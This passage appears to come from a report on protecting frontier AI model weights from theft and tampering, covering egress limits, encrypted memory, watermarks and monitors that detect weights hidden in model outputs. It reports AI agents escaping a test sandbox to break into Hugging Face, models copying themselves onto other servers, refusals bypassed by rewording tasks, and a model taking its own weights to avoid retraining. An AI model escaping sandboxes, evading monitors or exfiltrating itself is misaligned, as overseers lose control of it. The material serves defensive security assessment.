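Practice elsewhere may be less strict. In an undated talk, *Security*, a speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, but expected developers to keep weights increasingly inside data centres. General security standards also leave gaps. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods designed for office networks may not cope with the amount of data in an AI data centre. It adds that current standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, which are stray signals that a spy can use to work out what a machine is doing.

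Outside reviews in 2026 revealed more about how developers monitor their own AI agents, which can act as insiders, than about how they keep out spies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI was using on July 21. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but it now monitors those of its most capable models. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report that month. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone assessing a developer only from its published description should allow for a similar gap.

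### What the SL5 draft requires

The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), which is a preliminary draft, not a government rule. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. An enclave contains only the machines that need direct access to the weights, and these run only code that the developer has tested and signed.

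The draft requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a theft would take too long "even if attempts go undetected". It doesn't give a figure for the limit, so each organisation has to set one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The rule is meant for models that are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. For other models, the draft requires other controls.

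Developers can stay under the limit by doing more of the work inside the enclave. For example, they can remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or send out only a summary of an experiment. Transfers over the limit have to go on encrypted drives. The limit doesn't protect those drives, so their safety depends on the encryption keys and the people carrying the drives. The draft requires two people for critical operations on the weights, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

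The wider network around the enclaves has no outside connections and no public services, so the draft mainly suits a company that runs powerful models internally for research. A developer that sells access to the same model over the internet has to keep a copy elsewhere, and that copy is easier to steal.

### Fewer people and programs with access

A thief could get the weights through any person, program or computer that can read them in full. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others found this unnecessary or impractical. A narrow interface reduces the conflict, because most researchers need to run, measure or fine-tune a model, and a program can do that for them without giving them a copy of the weights.

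Weights are easier to protect than the ideas behind them, because a developer can collect its weights on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's security levels to training methods and design knowledge, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

An assessor can ask for a list of every copy of the weights, including backups, and every account and program that can read one, then check that the logs match it. A better test is to attempt a theft. At SL4, RAND expects both people and automated tools to test continually whether the weights can be taken out. A developer could run this test with a dummy file of the same size and report how much of it got out and how long its staff took to notice.

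### Encryption and scrambled memory

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects them during the calculation. The hardware allows only approved code to read the memory and encrypts data moving between the main processor and the AI chips, so even the owner of a rented machine can't simply read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for weight security, although it wasn't ready for regular use in mid-2024.

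This protection still has gaps. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights remain unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, where somebody with physical access might read them. The protected area extends to one rack of machines at most, and a single older machine in the group can break the protection. The paper estimates that the protection increases delay by roughly 10% to 20%, and gives this as a reason most services run without it. The SL5 draft notes that chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks.

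CloakLM makes it harder for a thief to use a copy of the chip's memory. Ordinary software stores a model's layers in order and in long unbroken stretches, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM shuffles the layers as it loads them and scatters each one across the memory in 2 MB pages. It keeps a map of the pages, so the model works as before. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of memory laid out in unbroken stretches fell from 91% to 2%. Shuffling took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and repeating it every 1,000 model steps caused no measurable slowdown.

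In their test of a memory theft, Jain and colleagues reassembled up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in that time. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in $32!$ ways, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, far too many to try. But neighbouring pieces of a weight matrix may have recognisable statistics, and the test doesn't rule out a program that uses these to match pages without trying every order. CloakLM also doesn't protect against someone who controls the server's own software, because that person can read the map.

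### Marks that identify a stolen copy

A watermark doesn't stop a theft, but it can show whose copy leaked. In one simple scheme, the developer picks $n$ secret positions in the weights and nudges each one up or down by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a typical weight, using a different pattern for each copy it gives out. If a suspicious model later turns up, the developer subtracts the original weights and checks whether the differences match one of the patterns. If the thief's changes have added random noise of $\eta$ times a typical weight, the right pattern stands out from chance by about

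$$z = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\eta}$$

standard deviations. With a million marked positions, nudges of 1% and noise of 50%, $z$ is 20, which is far too large to be a coincidence. So a mark that is too faint to affect the model can survive rough treatment. A thief with two differently marked copies could find many of the marks by comparing them, however, and training a new model on the stolen one's answers would leave the marks behind altogether.

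In January 2024, somebody posted one of Mistral's models online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy. A watermark may help identify a leaker, but it can't undo the leak. It also doesn't help against a spy who runs the model in private, because the developer never gets anything to test.

### Recomputing a server's answers

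A thief who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers by choosing between words that all sound natural. A filter for strange text would miss this. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking whether the model should have produced exactly those words.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. Suppose the options are "sat" at 0.5, "lay" at 0.3 and "slept" at 0.2, and the random number is 0.62. "Sat" covers the range from 0 to 0.5 and "lay" covers the range from 0.5 to 0.8, so the server should pick "lay". The random numbers come from a recorded starting value, the seed, so a trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the choice and detect that the server broke the rules if it sent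 "slept" instead.

The trusted machine checks a finished answer by reading it in one pass instead of generating it again. Reading typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generating does. The machine needs to check only a random sample of answers, provided the thief can't predict which ones.

Numerical noise limits the method. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. When rounding to three digits after every step, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The order on an AI chip can depend on how busy the chip is, and a change in order slightly changes the probabilities. If the random number is 0.4999, a shift in the probability of "sat" from 0.5000 to 0.4998 changes the word. In the researchers' experiments, noise made more than one choice possible for about 2% of tokens.

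A thief can hide information only where the checker would accept more than one token. A position where it would accept $A$ tokens can carry at most $\log_2 A$ bits, so two acceptable tokens allow one bit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry stolen data, slowing a theft at least 200-fold. Copying a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the weights 16-fold first would cut that to about 12 days.

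The paper is inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of results. If these are rates per token, a legitimate 500-token answer would set off five alarms on average at 1%, while only about one such answer in 20 would set off any at 0.01%. The guarantee holds only if the checking machine and the logs can be trusted and the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as varying the timing of the answers.

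### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how to combine suspicions from many answers. A patient thief can keep each answer within the normal range, and a developer who reacts to every odd token will soon be reacting to noise. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a solution. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers. Both tested the idea on open models, not on a company's live service.

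Their monitor works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. It starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after every answer:

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(1 + \lambda_j(A_j - q)\bigr)$$

$A_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and $\lambda_j$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor fixes before it sees the answer. With $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest, these average out to 1, as in a fair game. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, so the monitor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 200. Including the risk that the estimate of $q$ was too low, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.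 If a theft makes half of all answers suspicious, the evidence in this example typically reaches 200 after about 13 answers.

A mismatch is suspicious only if the correct token won by a clear margin, because noise mostly affects near-ties. Counting every mismatch would be almost useless, since 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one. The real monitor runs seven versions of the bet with different margins and averages them.

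When the simulated thief didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every theft, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties and was much harder to catch. The table shows the highest rate the researchers tested for this thief.

| Model | Honest tokens that failed to match | Stolen bits per token | Thefts caught within 250 answers |
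|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The theft was easiest to hide in the two models with the most noise. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which, like Kimi K3, use only some of their parameters for each token. Tiny rounding differences may add noise by changing which parameters such a model uses, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to establish this. A developer would have to measure the noise on its own servers, and do so again whenever the model, the software or the mix of prompts changed.

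At 0.03 bits per token, the undetected thief would need about 260 trillion tokens to copy 1 TB. Public guesses about OpenAI's output range from 0.4 to 2 trillion tokens a day, so stealing uncompressed weights would take at least four months, even if every answer carried stolen data. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Recomputing answers therefore protects large weights much better than small secrets, including any keys that protect the weights elsewhere.

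The researchers also tried the earlier token-by-token test, raising the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This rule missed every theft by the thief without the seed and raised false alarms on nearly all honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed this alarm rule, and its failure doesn't affect their limit on how much a thief could hide.

### Altering the weights where they are kept

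RAND's levels rate protection against theft, so a good rating doesn't establish that nobody could tamper with the weights. The people best placed to tamper with them are those who can write to the storage, run the training, or maintain the software that prepares and loads a model. An outsider who takes over one of their accounts has the same access. Limits on outgoing data don't hinder any of them, because an edit is sent in.

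Checksums make changes to a stored file easy to detect. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short number, the checksum, which is often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the weights produces an unrelated checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same checksum as the original. At 1 GB a second, checking a 1 TB model takes about 17 minutes. But a saboteur who can also replace the recorded checksum can make it match the altered model.

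A digital signature solves this if the developer protects the signing key. The developer signs the checksum with this secret key, and each server verifies the signature with the matching public key before loading the weights. A saboteur without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The secret key should stay in separate hardware, and no one should be able to use it alone.

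A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, so it can't catch bad training examples that a saboteur slipped in months before the signing. Developers convert models to smaller number formats before using them, which changes every checksum. Each conversion needs its own signature, and a second machine should be able to reproduce it exactly. Otherwise a saboteur could make the edit during conversion and leave the original untouched.

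Someone could also change the weights in memory after the server has checked the file. Recomputing answers on a trusted machine can catch this, because altered weights give different probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related method by Karvonen and others that could almost always recognise a model running at reduced precision within 300 tokens. An edit that acts only under a hidden condition is harder to catch. If the edit visibly affects 100 answers and the trusted machine checks a random 1% of all answers, the chance that it checks at least one of those 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the saboteur needs the edit to act only once, the check would probably miss it.

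An assessor can test these defences without risking a real model. The developer's staff change one bit in a test copy, which the server should then refuse to load. The assessor can then ask for a small change to a model already in memory and time how long the developer takes to notice.

### What intruders have reached

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, running them as agents in an isolated environment with some of their usual safeguards switched off. While working on the test problems, agents used a flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material related to the tests. They ran their own code on 41 of its production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Another download, from a user's private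 account, was 731 MB, much smaller than a frontier model but larger than many low-rank adapters.

OpenAI's technical report also describes attacks on its own systems. Agents gained administrator control of a group of machines in its research environment and obtained login tokens for services including its store of secrets. The account of those attacks doesn't state whether the agents reached any model's weights. Afterwards OpenAI locked down the weights of the models involved, moved them to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys. It may have taken those steps to stop anyone from running the models again, so they aren't evidence of a theft.

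Agents also tampered with a software cache, replacing a trusted package with their own under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. A check of the developer's signature, not just the name, should have rejected it. But signatures don't protect against an attacker who has the signing key, and the agents also obtained a key that the same service used to sign administrators' passes. They used it to make passes for themselves.

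A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents reached the internet again on July 8, and the alert that led to a full response came 11 days later, on July 19. OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. If the agents had been taking the weights of a 1 TB model and the response had been equally slow, an egress limit of 100 GB a day would not have been enough, because the whole model could have been copied out in ten days.

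Anthropic had an intrusion of its own that autumn. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its rules for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. By Anthropic's account, the separation between its business systems and its models held. Still, the intrusion shows that a supplier's software can let attackers into a company that guards its models carefully, and stolen messages might help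 them choose whom to approach next.

On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026) reported that the company saw no sign of access to weights, and Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone could record plans and technical ideas, but not terabytes of weights. If the accusation is true, the case supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' view that ideas are harder to protect than weights.

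The known leaks of weights came from people who already had a copy. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company shared it with approved researchers, and the leaked copy of a Mistral model came from a customer. Tighter security in the developers' own data centres would not have stopped either leak.

### What the lack of a known theft shows

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly established that an intruder had stolen the weights of a leading developer's best closed model. How reassuring this is depends on who the thief would be. If $p$ is the probability of a theft before taking the silence into account, and $d$ is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, then

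$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. For a thief who would probably boast, sell the model or post it online, $d$ might be 90%, and the silence lowers the probability to about 2%. For an intelligence agency that keeps the model to itself, $d$ might be 10%, and the probability falls only to 18%.

The second case is realistic. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also says that most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. A developer may also know about a theft and keep quiet, since California's reporting rule covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

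The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that vandals and criminals haven't been stealing and spreading the best closed models, but it is very weak evidence about theft by states. On state theft, an assessor learns more from a recent attempt by skilled testers to steal a dummy file, especially if the developer's security staff didn't know the test was coming.

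## What a thief needs after the theft, and what can be had without one

A thief who gets the weights out still has to run them. A 1 TB model needs at least 1 TB of memory on accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB, so a standard server of eight has 1,128 GB, which holds the model and leaves 128 GB for the conversations it is working on. A 6 TB model needs at least 43 of these chips, and in practice 48, because they come in servers of eight.

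### Renting the computers

The thief can rent this hardware. The older H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, and in mid-October 2026 it was advertised at $3.53 an hour but actually rented for $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table uses the lower price and rounds up to whole servers of eight H100s.

| Task | Memory needed | 141 GB chips, at least | H100s, in whole servers | Rent per day |
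|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a 1 TB model | 1 TB | 8 | 16 | $1,050 |
| Run a 6 TB model | 6 TB | 43 | 80 | $5,260 |
| Retrain every weight of a model with 1 trillion parameters | 16 TB | 114 | 200 | $13,150 |

Newer chips cost more to rent but are faster and have more memory. On November 28, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A server of eight B200s, which can hold a 1 TB model, therefore costs about $1,830 a day to rent.

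The last row of the table assumes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its correction, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages. Some training software uses less. The 1.2 TB quoted earlier for GPT-3 is about 7 bytes per parameter, and at that rate a trillion parameters would need 49 of the 141 GB chips instead of 114.

Most thieves wouldn't need to retrain every weight. They could train a low-rank adapter, which adds new numbers to the model, and only those numbers would need the extra memory that training requires. An adapter with 100 million numbers takes 1.6 GB at 16 bytes each, so a computer that can run the model can usually train an adapter for it too, a few examples at a time.

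The computation is also cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a thief trains a trillion-parameter model on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each, about the number that made some models broadly malicious. This would take $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the thief's software runs at only a tenth of that speed, 16 H100s would finish in under three hours, for about $120.

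So the objection that a thief would need scarce computers is weak if the thief only wants to run one altered copy. Getting computers may still be hard for someone who can't rent them under a real name, but a rental company that accepts the customer may not be able to tell what the customer is running. Confidential computing would hide stolen weights from the machine's owner as well as it hides a developer's own weights.

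### Repairing a compressed copy

The cost is higher if the thief had to compress the weights heavily to get them out. To repair their 1.5-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training text. One H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed would take 25 hours to do this, at a cost of about $70.

Nobody has published the equivalent for a frontier model. If a billion tokens were also enough for a trillion-parameter model, the repair would take about 17,000 chip-hours and cost $46,000. If the amount of text had to grow in proportion to the model, the repair would cost about $30 million. A model that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token would need about a tenth as much in either case. A criminal group could afford the low end of this range, but the high end is more realistic for a government or a large company, which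 might prefer to steal a bigger file slowly instead.

### One copy and many

A single loaded copy of a model can run many agents at once. A 1 TB model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, similar to Kimi K3, needs about two operations per parameter used to generate a token. At a tenth of their rated speed, 16 H100s could therefore generate 8,000 tokens a second. That would be enough to run 160 agents at 50 tokens a second each, if their conversations fitted into the memory left after loading the model.

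A gang looking for flaws in one company's software may not need more than 160 agents. But the same 16 chips would produce only about 0.7 billion tokens a day, while the lowest public guess about OpenAI's output is 400 billion. Matching that would take more than 9,000 H100s and $600,000 a day. Scarce hardware therefore limits plans that depend on scale, such as automating AI research or replacing a large workforce, but hardly affects those that need only one good answer or a few capable agents.

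A state with its own data centres can use stolen weights most easily. It can repair a compressed copy, retrain all the weights, try many edits and run thousands of agents without dealing with a rental company. A criminal group can probably afford to run only one or a few copies, and would mostly want to remove the model's refusals. An insider may find the copying easier than anyone else, because a portable drive avoids the network limits, but then has to rent machines or find a buyer. Someone who knows the developer's software will also get the model working sooner than a stranger who has only the weights.

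### An AI that copies itself

An AI that steals its own weights may be very good at setting up software, but it starts without money, a legal identity or a building. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities it would need, which are getting resources, copying itself and coping with new problems in the real world. In 2024, METR described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat, which it called rogue replication.

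The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then split the problem into parts with RepliBench, a benchmark with 20 groups of tasks on obtaining money, computers and weights, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. Early in 2025 the best models could rent cloud computers and take weights from behind simple security, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 task groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining computers and money, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. The tasks were simplified and often used simulated banks and cloud companies. AISI says a model that can't do these tasks probably can't carry out the whole process, but it doesn't treat success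 on all of them as proof that a model could.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the parts together by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model there. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, copied a Qwen model. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

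| Model doing the work | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The Claude models could already break in routinely. Within nine months they got better at the steps that follow, moving a file of about 119 GB and getting it to run on an unfamiliar machine. AISI had found models weak at roughly these steps. GPT-5.4 completed the whole task 33% of the time, while GPT-5 never did. Refusals were common but unreliable. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, but rewording the task as a competition or a safety test often got around the refusals.

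The copies could also copy themselves. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no further human help. In separate tests of the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third, where the flaws were of different kinds.

A copy that can keep trying can spread even if its success rate is low. The population grows when each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. If each attempt took an hour and had a 6% chance of success, a copy that lasted one day would make about 1.4 new copies on average. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes the same effect in an isolated test network, where individual break-ins were unreliable but the surviving copies retried difficult targets until something worked. That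 worm used a model small enough to run on a single chip.

Growth also depends on a supply of suitable targets, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle in practice. Few servers on the internet have the right chips. The test servers each had one easy flaw, nobody defending them, and a password stored where real companies seldom leave one. The agents also knew the target's name in advance. Real defences don't always keep agents out, though, since OpenAI's agents broke into a working company's systems in July. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who singled out the speed of improvement as "genuinely new".

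### Television boxes

The shortage of suitable servers matters less if a model can run on cheap devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports that Anthropic got a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters to run, though very slowly, across 15 Android television boxes that each cost about $55 and have 4 GB of memory.

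Zhou and Freeman also released a worm into a simulated network of eight machines. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. Extrapolating from past progress, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

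Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the models, that the models had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). These are fair objections to the forecast, which concerns real devices, but not to the narrower result that a model can set up another model on a machine it hasn't seen before.

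华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives figures for judging the scale. The model on the 15 boxes wrote 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. A criminal network called Kimwolf once controlled more than 2 million devices, many of them boxes of this kind. In groups of 15, they could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s, which anyone can rent for $110 an hour. The number of copies is therefore a much better guide to how hard a self-copying AI would be to remove than to what it could accomplish.

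The largest models could not hide this way. Nolan mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. At the same ratio of boxes to parameters, a model that size would need nearly 2,900 boxes, and every token would have to pass through most or all of them over household connections. It would need a data centre instead, where somebody owns the machines and pays for the electricity.

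In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website, without being told to, instead of copying them from its own machine. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. An AI that wanted its aims carried on could do the same with any open-weight model and put those aims in the prompt. An egress limit wouldn't hinder it, because it would send out only the prompt and not its own weights. However, the substitute would be less capable and might drop the aims if they conflicted with its own training.

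AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, but a model has taken its own weights in an arranged situation. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given a chance to take its weights, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Models have since become much more able to carry out such an attempt. Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

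### Models that nobody has to steal

RAND says a thief gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights. The developer can't see the thief's requests, close an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has the same freedom. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's refusals and that users can switch off any separate monitoring.

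A thief therefore gains only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best free one. AISI, using outside data, put that gap at four to eight months in late 2025. The gap depends on which model is stolen. An open model with 27 billion parameters did as well on Air and colleagues' copying task as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, but far worse than Claude Opus 4.6.

The gap also limits how long a theft can take and still be useful. If copying the weights takes six months, open-weight models may have caught up by the time the thief finishes, so the theft would be nearly pointless even if nobody noticed it. Someone who steals an unreleased model has longer to profit from it, because the developer may be months away from selling it and open-weight developers may be even further behind.

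For a saboteur, open models don't replace access to the developer's servers. Altering a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 doesn't change the copy that a company or government already trusts with its work. To reach those users, the saboteur has to change the model they use or persuade them to switch to the altered one.

### Taking abilities through the front door

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, copies abilities without copying weights. It uses the channel that the developer has to keep open for customers. Ten billion tokens are about 20 GB at two bytes each. A distiller can collect them through many accounts over several months, and a limit on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte of weights for weeks would still let all the tokens through.

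The distiller has a harder job than the thief in other ways. It needs its own model and the computers to train it, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually fall well short of the original. It also gets only the text the stronger model outputs, so refusals and monitoring still have some effect.

American agencies still consider distillation a serious loss. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), published in September, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of their work and accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that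 is right, Kimi K3, the largest free model available in July, owed part of its ability to a closed model whose weights were never stolen.

The advisory gives little evidence outsiders could check, and at least one detail can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The advisory also doesn't estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, which a reader would need to know to judge whether the word "core" is justified.

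NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale on which the companies do it, and to their use of middlemen to get around American firms' terms of use and regional restrictions. Distillation can't fully explain a model like Kimi K3, because a company has to be able to train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters before billions of tokens of another model's answers are much use to it. But a company with that skill can still save a lot of time by distilling. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

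An outsider can also recover a small fraction of a model's weights through the interface. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the exact final layer of a production language model without training anything. That layer is exposed because the model multiplies its weights by the previous layer's output to get the scores for the next token, while the earlier layers sit behind many non-linear steps. In a trillion-weight model that represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the final layer has about a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Since then, the large-scale copying that the agencies describe has targeted abilities, and a company that wants a competitive product has little reason to care whether its weights match the original's.

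### What size and security protect against

Size and security mostly protect against misuse of the very best models, and only until a free model of similar ability appears. Until then, they keep a thief from getting the newest closed model without its safeguards. AISI argues that even this delay is valuable, because defenders can use it to fix software and prepare for abilities they know are coming. If progress speeds up, a lead of the same few months will mean a bigger difference in ability, and theft will be worth more.

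Egress limits protect much less against catastrophe in general. If a model with openly available weights is capable of causing one, securing a closed model of equal ability doesn't help. Egress limits also don't stop a saboteur from editing the weights in place, or a model from acquiring bad goals during its developer's own training.

Open-weight models are also a rough test of the closeness argument. Since July 2026, anyone with a few servers has been able to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters however they liked, and no catastrophe has followed. Perhaps nobody competent has tried, or a lasting goal is hard to install, or a model of that ability still can't cause a catastrophe even with such a goal. The last explanation would be the least reassuring, because it would stop being true as open-weight models improved.

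To find out how much protection a closed model's security provides, an assessor should therefore test the best open-weight models, with their refusals removed, on the same dangerous tasks as the closed model. Guarding the closed model's weights adds almost nothing against misuse on tasks where the open models do equally well, but it matters on tasks where only the closed model succeeds, until the open models catch up.
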